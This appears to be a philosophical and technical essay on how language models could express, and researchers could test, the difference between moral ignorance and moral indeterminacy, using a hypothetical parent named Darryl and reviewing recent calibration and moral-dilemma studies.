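A model can reply "It's a borderline case", but researchers often want an answer they can score. To compare the formats they might use, suppose someone asks a model whether Darryl acted permissibly in each of these cases.

- Case A: He looked away for 35 seconds, which, like 30, is borderline. The model knows all the relevant facts.
- Case B: He looked away for either one second or five minutes, and the two are equally likely.
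- Case C: There is a 30% chance that he looked away for one second, a 40% chance that it was 35 seconds and a 30% chance that it was five minutes.
- Case D: He looked away for five seconds. The model finds two views of parenthood equally plausible, one that allows small risks and one that forbids every avoidable risk.

A model asked for one number could reasonably answer 50% in all four cases. Putting the number into words doesn't help if the words only convey how sure the model is. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure whether a model's wording matches its confidence. They use a second model to score how decisively an answer makes each assertion, from 0 to 1, and compare this with the share of 20 further answers that support the assertion. For an answer with one assertion, the score is

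1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose the model writes "It may have been permissible", which gets 0.5 for decisiveness, and half of the further answers agree. The score is 1 − |0.5 − 0.5| = 1, the maximum, whether the case is A or B. If the model instead always says decisively "This is a borderline case", it also scores 1. So the measure allows a model to identify a borderline case but doesn't reward it for doing so.

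### Intervals and separate scores

An interval can carry more information. Its lower end could be the model's credence that the act was determinately permissible, and its upper end could be 1 minus its credence that the act was determinately impermissible. The width is then the model's credence that there is no determinate answer. Case A gets 0 to 1, case C gets 0.3 to 0.7, and cases B and D get exactly 0.5. But people also use intervals when they cannot settle on an exact probability. A user who sees "0 to 1" for the 35 seconds will probably think that the model has no idea, which is the same mistake that "I don't know" causes about the glass.

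Another option is to score the support for a claim separately from the case against it. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) asks a model whether it can verify a claim and, separately, whether it can refute it. The method repeats each question and takes the majority answer. It treats the model's knowledge as inconsistent if the model can do both, and as incomplete if it can do neither.

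One of their examples is the claim that the discovery of America took place in 1492. The model could neither verify nor refute this, because views differ about who discovered America. Allen and colleagues describe the result as incomplete knowledge, but knowing more dates might not have helped, because the doubt may be about what counts as discovering a continent where people already lived. Similarly, a model that could neither verify nor refute that Darryl acted permissibly might lack the facts, as in case B, or have all of them, as in case A.

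The two scores become more useful if they work like the credences in Field's theory, which are both 0 in case A and both 0.5 in case B. The probability of indeterminacy is then 1 minus the sum of the scores, but a user has to know to calculate it.

### The three-part report

A three-part report states that amount outright. It gives the probabilities that the claim is determinately true, indeterminate and determinately false, in that order.

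| | One number | Interval | Can it verify or refute? | Three-part report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: borderline, all facts known | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Neither | (0, 1, 0) |
| B: one second or five minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.5 | Neither | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| C: a mixture of A and B | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Neither | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) |
| D: two rival moral views | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.5 | Neither | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |

The single number is the figure for "permissible" plus half of the middle figure. In case C, that gives 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5. A user who has only the 0.5 cannot recover the full report. With the full report, someone deciding whether to look for camera footage can see that the footage is certain to settle case B, has a 60% chance of settling case C and would be useless in case A.

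The middle figure must represent only indeterminacy. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache also ask models for three scores, but their middle score is the degree to which a claim's truth value is "unknown, undetermined, or inherently uncertain". Case B fits "unknown" and case A fits "undetermined", so a model could correctly give both a high middle score.

They also use a version in which the three scores must sum to 1, where the wording causes a further problem. One of their test claims is that the number of stars in the universe is even. The probability that this is true is about 0.5, and the probability that its truth value is unknown is close to 1. These sum to more than 1 because a claim can be both true and unknown. The figures in a three-part report can sum to 1, since no claim is both determinately true and indeterminate.

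In their other version, the three scores are independent, so a model can give high scores for both truth and falsity. They recommend this for moral dilemmas such as lying to save an innocent life. It may be a good way to show that there are strong reasons on both sides, but such a dilemma can still have a determinate answer. A user also can't treat these scores as probabilities when deciding whether more information is worth gathering.

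Epistemicists can use the three-part report too, if its middle figure is labelled "borderline". On their reading of "determinately", the report for case A is still (0, 1, 0). The model can then address separately, in words, whether a hidden answer exists.

### Which kind of ignorance?

The three-part report is the same in cases B and D, even though footage would settle only case B. The model therefore also has to specify whether its ignorance is factual or moral. When a case involves both kinds, the model can state how its report would change if it learned the facts or the correct moral view.

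Suppose Darryl looked away for either 5 or 35 seconds, with equal probability, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the two views of parenthood. On the lenient view, 5 seconds is permissible and 35 seconds is borderline. On the strict view, both are impermissible. Each of the four combinations of duration and view has a probability of 0.25.

| What the model learns | Three-part report |
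|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) |
| He looked away for 5 seconds | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| He looked away for 35 seconds | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| The lenient view is correct | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| The strict view is correct | (0, 0, 1) |

No footage could settle this case by itself. A conclusive argument for the strict view would settle it without footage, and a conclusive argument for the lenient view would make the footage worth finding. The first line of the table doesn't contain this information.

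Case D also assumes that one of the two views is correct. Someone who thinks nothing makes either view correct would report (0, 1, 0) instead. As Dworkin would insist, they would need a reason for this beyond being unable to choose between the views.

### Saying it in words

Plain words can name the source of doubt directly. The following answers would fit the four cases.

| | A possible answer |
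|---|---|
| A | "Thirty-five seconds is a borderline case. One second would clearly be fine and five minutes clearly wouldn't, but I don't think there is a definite answer here, and more details wouldn't produce one." |
| B | "I don't know, because I can't tell how long he looked away. If it was one second, it was fine. If it was five minutes, it was wrong. Footage would settle it." |
| C | "I don't know how long he looked away. Footage might settle the question, but it might also show that he looked away for about half a minute, which would be a borderline case." |
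| D | "I know what happened, but I'm undecided about whether parents may take small risks of this kind. I think there is an answer, and that it depends on which view of parenthood is right." |

The answer for case A places the act between clear cases, as "It's around two-thirds full" does for a glass. This is more useful to a parent than hearing that the matter is difficult. Some of Dorr's other suggestions work better for glasses than for moral questions. "It's hard to say" could express any of the four kinds of doubt, and "It's sort of permissible" may sound as if Darryl did something slightly wrong.

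Words for ignorance and indeterminacy don't help if a model gives a verdict regardless. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, users then lose the other reasonable meanings of a word, as well as the grey zone, which disappears when a model forces borderline cases under a definite label. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", which a state law prohibited. A list made from only "yes" and "no" answers would not show which books were borderline.

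### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude, encourages Claude to try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" (quoted by rickmossart in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*). Metaethical positions are views about what morality is, and some of them, such as Gamester's expressivism, leave more moral questions without an answer than others do. A model that followed this advice would therefore have some doubt about whether a hard moral question has an answer at all, and one confidence figure cannot express that doubt.

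The advice is about what Claude should believe and doesn't by itself settle how Claude should report it. Mowshowitz also lists "calibrated" among the qualities of honesty in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, but calibration is hard to apply to a question with no correct answer. Anthropic writes in its own summary, *Claude’s new constitution*, that it wants Claude to show good judgment when facing moral uncertainty and disagreement. But a question can be indeterminate without uncertainty or disagreement, as when everyone agrees that a case is borderline.

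OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of the new version's five values is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in an earlier version.

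These principles give a model a reason to report ignorance and indeterminacy separately, though they don't tell it to. A model that is sure the 35 seconds is borderline would misdescribe its own state if it said it was uncertain of the answer. Another of OpenAI's five values is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A user needs to know which kind of doubt the model has in order to choose sensibly between looking for footage, thinking harder about parenthood and simply making up their mind.

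Worked examples would make the requirement clearer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A pair of examples like Dorr's two glasses would be harder to get right by accident, because the information is the same in both but the right replies differ.

### False precision

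The second decimal place in a report of (0.31, 0.42, 0.27) may mean nothing, even though the report looks more informative than "This may be borderline". Kim and Kang found that the probability a model assigned to the same answer could change severalfold depending on the text before it. If a model's figures are that unstable, giving three of them instead of one only makes the answer look more exact.

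Higher-order vagueness also limits how exact the figures could be. If the three must sum to 1, a model asked about 12 seconds has to give the middle one an exact share, even if it is unsettled how much belongs there. The word "borderline" works better because it is itself vague and doesn't suggest an exact limit. Near the edge of the borderline range, the model can say "This is probably fine, though it's getting close to the unclear range."

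A report in whole numbers can also mislead, since (0, 1, 0) means certainty that the case is indeterminate, and few people can justify that certainty. A model that gives the strict view of parenthood a 10% chance of being correct and is otherwise sure that 35 seconds is borderline should report (0, 0.9, 0.1).

Users may also stop thinking once they have a figure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of American law school rankings. Before the rankings became dominant, applicants compared the schools' missions and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, they could rely on the ranking. Being told "There is a 90% chance that this has no answer" could similarly discourage a parent from thinking about the other 10%. A model could round its figures and explain them, for example by saying, "I'm fairly sure this is borderline, but there's a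 small chance it was plainly wrong, because a stricter view of parenthood may be correct."

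## How could one test what a model's middling confidence means?

A model can call Darryl's 35 seconds a borderline case and then treat it in all its other answers as if some fact about it were merely unknown. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for ambiguous questions. Models recognised the ambiguity when asked about it but rarely mentioned it when they were just answering the question. So the label "borderline" is weak evidence until a researcher has checked whether the model's other answers fit it.

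The five tests below show how a model treats a case, but not whether it is right to treat it that way. Each can mislead when used alone.

### Supplying the missing facts

Suppose a model gives 50% to the claim that Darryl acted permissibly, and a researcher then adds to the prompt what a camera recorded. If the 50% reflected uncertainty about how long he looked away, it should move towards 0% or 100%. If the prompt already included the fact that he looked away for 35 seconds, and the model gave 50% because it treated that as borderline, more details about the park should leave the 50% unchanged.

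The researcher has to measure how far the figure moves, regardless of direction. If one second and five minutes are equally likely, the figure goes to 1 in half the cases and to 0 in the other half, so the new figures still average 0.5, but the average distance moved is 0.5. For 35 seconds, the distance is 0. If the model gives a 30% chance to one second, 40% to 35 seconds and 30% to five minutes, the average distance is 0.3.

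This test cannot separate moral ignorance from indeterminacy, because both can remain after the model has been given the facts. To detect moral ignorance, the researcher can add "Assume that parents may take small risks of this kind" in one conversation and "Assume that parents must avoid every avoidable risk" in another. The model should give a clear verdict on a 5-second diversion under both assumptions, but its verdict on a 35-second diversion should remain unclear under the lenient one.

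*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar two-step procedure that Chen and Zhang developed for groups of people. Giving people more context reduces each person's uncertainty, and letting them deliberate reduces the differences between them. Using one remedy for both problems tends to reduce one problem and worsen the other.

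A model's stated confidence can also change because of irrelevant details. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for forecasts about stock returns and found that such details could make the forecasts ten times as inconsistent with one another. A researcher should therefore also add an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of Darryl's bench, and see how much the stated confidence changes.

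### Stipulating a threshold

Suppose a model is 50% confident that a man of 180 cm is tall. A researcher then adds "Count a man as tall if he is at least 178 cm" and asks again. If the doubt came only from the vagueness of "tall", the model's confidence should rise to 100%. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) make the same point about "few" in *VAQUUM*. Some earlier researchers had defined the word as less than 17% of the objects in question, which leaves no borderline cases.

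The researcher should decide which sense of the word is meant before setting a threshold, because otherwise the threshold may remove ambiguity as well as vagueness.

To test whether a model's doubt is only about the word "permissible", a researcher needs to define the word and then ask a further question. The prompt can say "For this question, count a diversion as permissible if it lasts no more than 40 seconds", and a model that follows instructions will then count 35 seconds as permissible. The researcher then asks whether a parent in Darryl's position should look away for 35 seconds. If the model is still undecided, its doubt was not only about the word.

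The middling confidence may still have been doubt about a word, because "should" could be vague too. It may also have been moral ignorance, since someone torn between two views of parenthood would answer both questions the same way. So this test can identify purely verbal vagueness but cannot separate moral ignorance from moral indeterminacy.

Changing the stipulated limit from 40 seconds to 30 is a useful check. If the model's advice about what a parent should do changes with the limit, the model is using a definition to settle a moral question, much as Cheryl did with the linguistic survey.

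### Running a series from 1 to 300 seconds

A researcher can ask about every duration from 1 to 300 seconds, each in a separate conversation. A model that treats the middle of the series as borderline should be confident at both ends and gradually less confident toward the middle.

Ignorance can produce the same slope. Suppose one model is certain that there is a sharp limit and thinks it equally likely to lie at each whole second from 25 to 34. Suppose another model matches its credence to the degree of determinacy, given ten sharpenings with those same limits. Both models will give the same figures. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) models vagueness as uncertainty about where a threshold lies, and compares this with Williamson's epistemicism.

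Averaging several runs can also create a slope that isn't in any of them. If the model draws a sharp line in each of ten runs, but at a different number of seconds each time, the average will fall gradually even though the model never treated any duration as borderline. The researcher therefore has to look at each run separately.

Despite this, the researcher can use the series to find the clear cases and the unclear range, then choose items from them for the other tests. The series also needs a control. Wong and colleagues had 203 people rate statements such as "There are many birds in the image" for pictures showing between 2 and 100 objects. Ratings for "many" rose with the number of objects and ratings for "few" fell, but ratings for the plain "There are birds in the image" stayed nearly level, so the slopes came from the vague words. The matching control for Darryl would be "Did he look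 away?", which should get a "yes" at every duration.

Wong and colleagues got different results when they measured the probability models gave a statement than when they asked the models for a rating. A slope that appears with only one of these methods may therefore be an artifact of that method.

Asking for a three-part report at each duration would add information that the slope lacks. At 30 seconds, a model that is unsure where a sharp limit falls should report (0.5, 0, 0.5), and one that thinks the case is indeterminate should report (0, 1, 0).

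### Asking about several claims at once

If a model gives 0.5 to each of five independent claims, probability theory requires it to give about 0.03 to the claim that all five are true. Under Schiffer's minimum rule for conjunctions, it would still give 0.5. The two predictions differ more with five claims than with two.

The researcher could ask how likely it is that five borderline claims are all true. One would be "Darryl's 35 seconds were permissible", and the others would be about a man's height, whether a cat is a kitten, whether a glass is pretty full and whether a party ended too late. The researcher could then ask how likely it is that five coins that have already landed out of sight are all heads. A model that answers 0.5 for the claims and 0.03 for the coins is treating the two sets differently, as it should if borderline cases call for ambivalence instead of uncertainty.

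A result of 0.03 for both sets would not show that the model treats the borderline claims as having unknown answers. Degrees of determinacy also multiply when the sharpenings are independent, so a model could give 0.03 while treating every borderline claim as indeterminate.

A result of 0.5 could also have other explanations. If claims with a probability of 0.5 are either all true or all false, their joint probability is also 0.5 under ordinary probability theory. Moral claims may be linked, for example if someone strict about parenting is likely to be strict about promises too. The model may also be bad at conjunctions. Andrews and Sarkar found that forecasts became less consistent as the logical relations between events became richer. The relevant measure is therefore the difference between the two sets. If a model gives 0.2 to the five coins and 0.45 to the borderline claims, only the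 extra 0.25 needs explaining.

The test works only with middling figures. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared a model's confidence on two-step questions with the product of its confidence in the steps. Its stated confidence differed from the product by only 0.06 on average, but this was because nearly all its figures were close to 1, which made the products close to 1 as well. When they instead measured confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers, the average difference was about 0.26.

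### Asking about a claim and its negation

On Field's theory, a model's credences in a claim and its negation should sum to less than 1 if the model takes the claim to be at least partly indeterminate, and to 1 if the claim is about a coin toss. The researcher has to ask for the two credences in separate conversations, since a model that sees both questions can get its second answer by subtracting the first from 1.

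A sum of 1 does not rule out indeterminacy, because only Field's theory requires a lower one.

When a model's confidences in a statement and its negation sum to less than 1, the cause may be ordinary incoherence, which can be large. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items that each had three possible labels, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The prompt stated that exactly one label applied. They asked about each label and its negation, which made 480 pairs. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sums differed from 1 by 0.293 on average when they read its confidence from the probability of "yes" or "no" as the first token, and by 0.122 when the model stated its confidence. By the first-token measure, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs, and the average sum was about 0.74.

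Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its average miss was 0.064, and its sums were slightly too high on average. They asked Jev every question twice to measure chance variation in its answers, and the average miss was about five times what that variation would produce. They also compared the two models at similar levels of confidence, because probabilities near 0 or 1 leave little room for a miss. They then repeated the comparison without labels whose negation was a double negative. A researcher asking about Darryl should likewise avoid phrases such as "not impermissible".

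The correction for a model's errors should come from control items that resemble the moral case. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on another law of probability and found that their persistent errors were specific to particular items, so subtracting a model's average error from every result would not be enough.

Putting confidence into words does not avoid the problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that neither people nor models assign probabilities to "likely" and "unlikely" that sum to 100%, although models come closer.

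Even when a model clearly rejects both a statement and its negation, it may be treating them as false rather than as neither true nor false. If half the apples in a bowl are red, neither "The apples are red" nor "The apples are not red" seems true. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tested models on such pairs and let them answer "true", "false" or "neither". One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rejected both statements in 97% of cases, but answered "neither" to both in only 1% and "false" to both in 58%. If the test had offered only "true" and "false", the model would have seemed to recognise almost every time that the statements were neither true nor false.

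Researchers can check three-part reports in a similar way. When the claim is negated, the figures for "determinately true" and "determinately false" should swap, and the middle figure should stay the same. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) derives further conditions for true, false and neither, covering a claim, a supposition and the claim conditional on that supposition.

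### Control items

All five tests need control items, whose status is already known. The table shows the results to expect from three kinds of control item if a model starts with a confidence of 0.5 on each.

| Control item | After more facts | After a stipulated threshold | Five such claims together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin lies under a cup. Is it heads? | Moves to 0 or 1 | No change | 0.03 |
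| A man is 180 cm. Is he tall? | No change | Moves to 0 or 1 | 0.03, or 0.5 under the minimum rule |
| Exactly one of two moral codes is correct, and they disagree about an act. Is it permissible? | No change | Settles the word but not what to do | 0.03 |

A test that does not separate the coin from the man's height in a given model cannot show how that model treats Darryl's case. In Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's format, for example, the middle score averaged 0.865 for items about ignorance and 0.345 for vague ones, so a high middle score there is not a sign of indeterminacy.

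Epistemicists will say that the question about the man's height has a hidden answer, so a question with no answer by construction is also useful. Wright's incompletely defined word "schmadult" can supply one. The prompt could say that everyone aged 21 or over is a schmadult, that nobody under 16 is, and that the definition contains nothing else. The question of whether an 18-year-old is a schmadult then has no answer. In the matching case of ignorance, the definition has a further clause about people from 16 to 20, but the page is torn and nobody has read that clause. The two prompts differ by one sentence, and a model that distinguishes ignorance from indeterminacy should choose to see the page only in the torn version.

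*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different kind of formally underdetermined question. It gives a model some of a person's preferences and asks questions that those preferences either settle or leave open. An open question can't be answered from the prompt, but the person may well have a preference that the prompt omits. Open questions therefore test whether a model notices that it has too little information, which is closer to ignorance than to indeterminacy.

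Control items should also match in subject, length and format. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows how to do this with 539 sets of three factual questions. Each set has a version with one right answer, a version with several acceptable answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and a version too unclear to answer. Human annotators checked every question.

The paper then applied 16 measures of uncertainty to five models. The measures overstated uncertainty when a question had several acceptable answers, because a model that knows *N* good answers may give each a probability of only 1/*N*. They understated it when a question was unclear, because the models picked one interpretation and answered it consistently.

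No such set exists for moral questions, and it would be hard to build one because people dispute which moral questions have answers. Stipulating that one of the two moral codes in the table is correct avoids this dispute, but a model may treat real moral questions differently from stipulated ones.

### Splitting uncertainty by clarifying the question

Some researchers try to divide a model's uncertainty into parts directly. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, take a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", have a model write several clarifications of it ("This country refers to the US") and collect answers to each clarified version. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the answer is always the same and 1 bit when two answers are equally common. The total then divides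 as follows:

total entropy = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within them

Hou and colleagues attribute disagreement between a model's answers under different clarifications to ambiguity in the question, and treat the entropy of the answers under each clarification as an estimate of what the model doesn't know. They tested the method on GPT-3.5, using the disagreement to pick out ambiguous questions. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100, the method scored 71.7 and the other methods in the comparison scored about 55. With clarifications taken from the dataset instead of a model, it scored 89.8.

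The next table applies the formula to the four Darryl cases from the comparison of answer formats, assuming that the clarifications supply only facts and that the model's answers to each version are as sure or as divided as its confidence.

| | Disagreement between clarifications | Entropy within them |
|---|---|---|
| A: 35 seconds, all facts known | 0 | 1 |
| B: one second or five minutes | 1 | 0 |
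| C: a mixture of A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D: two rival moral views | 0 | 1 |

The method separates A from B, but its usual labels are the wrong way round for this purpose. It would attribute the uncertainty in case B, where a fact is missing, to the question, and the uncertainty in case A, where nothing is missing, to the model's lack of knowledge. Like the first test, it works by supplying facts, so it also gives A and D the same figures. If the clarifications could also make the word "permissible" more precise, the method would classify the uncertainty in case A as ambiguity instead.

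Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, add that ambiguity depends partly on the model. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film, but a model with information about only one film has no alternatives to choose between. Tang and colleagues list a model's possible answers, have it write a clarification that should lead to each one, and keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again when shown the clarification. The model should abstain if no answers are left, give the answer if one is left, and ask what the user meant if there are several. When they tested whether earlier methods could detect the ambiguity that a particular model can resolve, most did little better than guessing.

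The method requires a valid clarification to leave exactly one right answer. If the case of Darryl's 35 seconds is indeterminate, no further fact can single out an answer, so the method should end with no answers and have the model abstain. It would do the same for a factual question the model knew nothing about.

### Why "reducible" and "irreducible" do not fit

Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness or unclear data and which no knowledge could reduce. The first resembles moral ignorance and the second resembles moral indeterminacy, but they may not be equivalent.

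Some ignorance cannot be reduced, however. We may never be able to find out whether the number of stars is even, but the question has an answer. People can sometimes remove indeterminacy. When neighbours agree that parties end at midnight, a borderline case becomes a clear one. Whether moral ignorance can be reduced depends on whether a good enough argument exists.

Researchers also disagree about what the two terms mean. *Position* describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". The learner's epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if the term means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain. The same is true of someone considering Darryl's five seconds who knows that either the lenient or the strict view of parenthood is correct, but not which.

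Whether uncertainty counts as reducible can also change during a conversation. If a user asks whether a parent acted permissibly and leaves out the duration, the uncertainty is irreducible given what the user has written so far, but a follow-up question would reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about models that can take actions, such as querying an unreliable source again. But whether the question about the parent has an answer does not depend on whether the model can ask for the duration.

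### Measuring how unclear a rule is

Related work measures disagreement about rules instead of a model's doubt about one case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) defines the ambiguity of a rule in a given situation as the entropy of the verdicts that reasonable interpreters reach. The entropy is 0 if five interpreters all agree on whether a response complies with a rule, and 0.97 bits if they split three to two.

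One study adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had five language models apply them to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them. Disagreement generally fell when all five models were told to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly. The study's other proposed remedy is to rewrite the rule until interpreters agree.

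Both remedies resemble stipulating a threshold, and they have the same limitation. Interpreters can agree about what a rule forbids and still wonder whether its threshold is in the right place.

Dong and colleagues separate people who are undecided from people who disagree with one another. They ask each rater whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case, and combine the two answers into a judgment from 0 to 1. If *x* is the average judgment, the ambiguity score is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The score is 1 both when every rater is at 0.5 and when half are at 0 and half at 1, but all of it comes from indecision within raters in the first case and from disagreement between them in the second.

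Indecision shared by all the raters fits a borderline case better than a split between them does, but shared ignorance would produce the same score. Combining the two answers also loses information that the negation test would keep, because a rater who thinks the policy neither permits nor prohibits a case gets the same 0.5 as one who thinks it does both.

The scores are comparable only within one set of cases and raters. Dong and colleagues often use language models as simulated raters. For 20 policies on university speech, the simulated raters' ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking from real people. That correlation is too weak for simulated raters to replace people when deciding which moral cases could serve as plain borderline controls.

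## Do current language models tell the two apart?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving a model matched moral cases that differ only in whether a fact is missing or the answer is indeterminate. The evidence comes from experiments with other aims. Some use moral dilemmas and let the model decline to give a verdict. Others use logic questions, sentences about groups or invented place names, so we can only infer from them how models handle moral questions. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026.

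### Separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache compared ignorance, vagueness and moral conflict, using one sentence for each. In April 2026 they asked four OpenAI models, the newest almost two years old, to score the sentences from 0 to 1 for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. The sentence for ignorance was "The number of stars in the universe is even", and the one for vagueness was "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall". The one for moral conflict called a lie that saves an innocent life both right and wrong. Each model scored each sentence five times, for a total of 20 answers per sentence. The table gives the averages. In the last column, the three scores had to sum to 1.

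| | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity | Indeterminacy when the scores sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (stars) | 0.160 | 0.865 | 0.280 | 0.482 |
| Vagueness (John) | 0.562 | 0.345 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| Moral conflict (the lie) | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 0.515 |

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache had predicted roughly these profiles: high indeterminacy for ignorance, fairly high truth with some indeterminacy for vagueness, and high truth and falsity together for the moral conflict. The models therefore responded differently to the three sentences. But because the prompt counts "unknown" as indeterminacy, the scores are almost the opposite of a three-part report, which would give (0.5, 0, 0.5) for the stars and a high middle figure for John if 1.75 metres is borderline.

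When the scores had to sum to 1, the middle scores for the stars and the lie were nearly equal. Someone who saw only those two scores could not tell which reflected an unknown number and which reflected a moral conflict.

The moral result is also hard to interpret. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache treat high truth and high falsity together as the sign of a real dilemma, and the three scores for the lie added up to more than 1 in 19 of 20 answers. But the sentence the models scored described the lie as both right and wrong. A truth score of 0.6 means that they partly agreed with that description, and doesn't show how true they would have found "The lie is right". The instructions also stated that a statement can be partly true and partly false at once, and Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache accept that the scores may partly reflect this.

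Because the experiment used only one sentence of each kind, the differences may come from the particular sentences rather than the kinds. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache report that another researcher, Tony Mason, repeated an earlier version of the experiment with models from five other companies and found sums above 1 in 84% of answers. Such sums are therefore probably not unique to OpenAI's models, but this result does not show that other models distinguish ignorance from vagueness.

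### Who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 a series of choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In the first version, the models had to choose a patient. People went against the majority choice in 17% of their answers, while eight of the models each did so in 0.2% to 6% of theirs.

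That difference does not show much about indecision, because the human figure combines the answers of many people, each of whom may have been sure. Dickerson and colleagues therefore added the option of flipping a coin. The models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the others, but still much less often than people did.

They then replaced the coin with other options: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the two are too similar, or "I need more information". The last option expresses ignorance. "Too similar" might fit a borderline comparison, but it would also fit patients with exactly equal claims. A model could have used these options to distinguish ignorance from indeterminacy, but the models rarely chose any of them. The experiment therefore shows a strong tendency to give a verdict, but not whether the models would have drawn the distinction.

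The rate at which people chose the coin is also not a good measure of how many cases were indeterminate. That rate was fairly even across the scenarios, most of which varied only one attribute. Some people may have been reluctant to decide who should live, whatever they thought about the comparison.

Training made the models indecisive more often, but mostly in the wrong cases. Dickerson and colleagues took four open models that never chose to flip a coin and trained them on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Afterwards the models often chose the coin, but more than 60% of those choices came in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. This may be partly because it is hard to predict when people will choose the coin. The best of the four models matched 66% of people's decisions, and a decision tree,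 a much simpler method trained on the same data, matched 64%.

### Characters who are torn

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a label that comes closer to moral indeterminacy. Lee and colleagues collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas and, for each, wrote descriptions of a character with particular values. The model had to say whether the character would find an action acceptable, and could answer "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous". "Ambiguous" was correct when the character endorsed the values on both sides equally, which, according to Lee and colleagues, makes the action's acceptability indeterminate. When the character saw the force of both sides but gave priority to one, the correct answer was "Yes" or "No".

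| Accuracy (%) | Both sides equal | One side has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 62.9 | 85.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5 | 24.1 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 12.5 | 97.0 |

Guessing would score 33%, so GPT-5 and DeepSeek-3.1 did worse than chance on the equally divided characters. No model had the highest score in both columns. Models that reason at length before answering were usually better than their predecessors at finding the side with priority but worse at recognising when neither side had it, although Claude 4 Sonnet improved on both.

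In one dilemma, someone at a bank could debit a customer's account without consent to save a woman's job. Qwen3-32B wrote that "maybe the answer is no", then that the character might see the debit as a necessary evil, and finally answered "No". Lee and colleagues found the same mismatch between hesitant reasoning and a definite answer in DeepSeek-3.1, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet tended to reason hesitantly when it answered "Ambiguous" and decisively when it did not.

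The low scores are good evidence that these models settle on a verdict too readily, even when a description makes clear that the character has none. A high score would be harder to interpret, because the questions are about what a character would accept, not what is right. A character who endorses two values equally may not have worked out which matters more, which would be moral ignorance. The dataset also lacks a matching set of characters whose values are left out of the description. A model might answer "Ambiguous" for them too, and then the label would not distinguish a character who has no verdict from one whose values the model doesn't know.

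### Split verdicts on hard dilemmas

Two other studies examined how a model's choices vary on moral items. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added morally irrelevant text, either emotionally positive or negative, to scenarios from MoralChoice, a collection that separates clear moral cases from highly ambiguous ones. In the ambiguous scenarios, the added text changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The changes were generally smaller in the clear cases.

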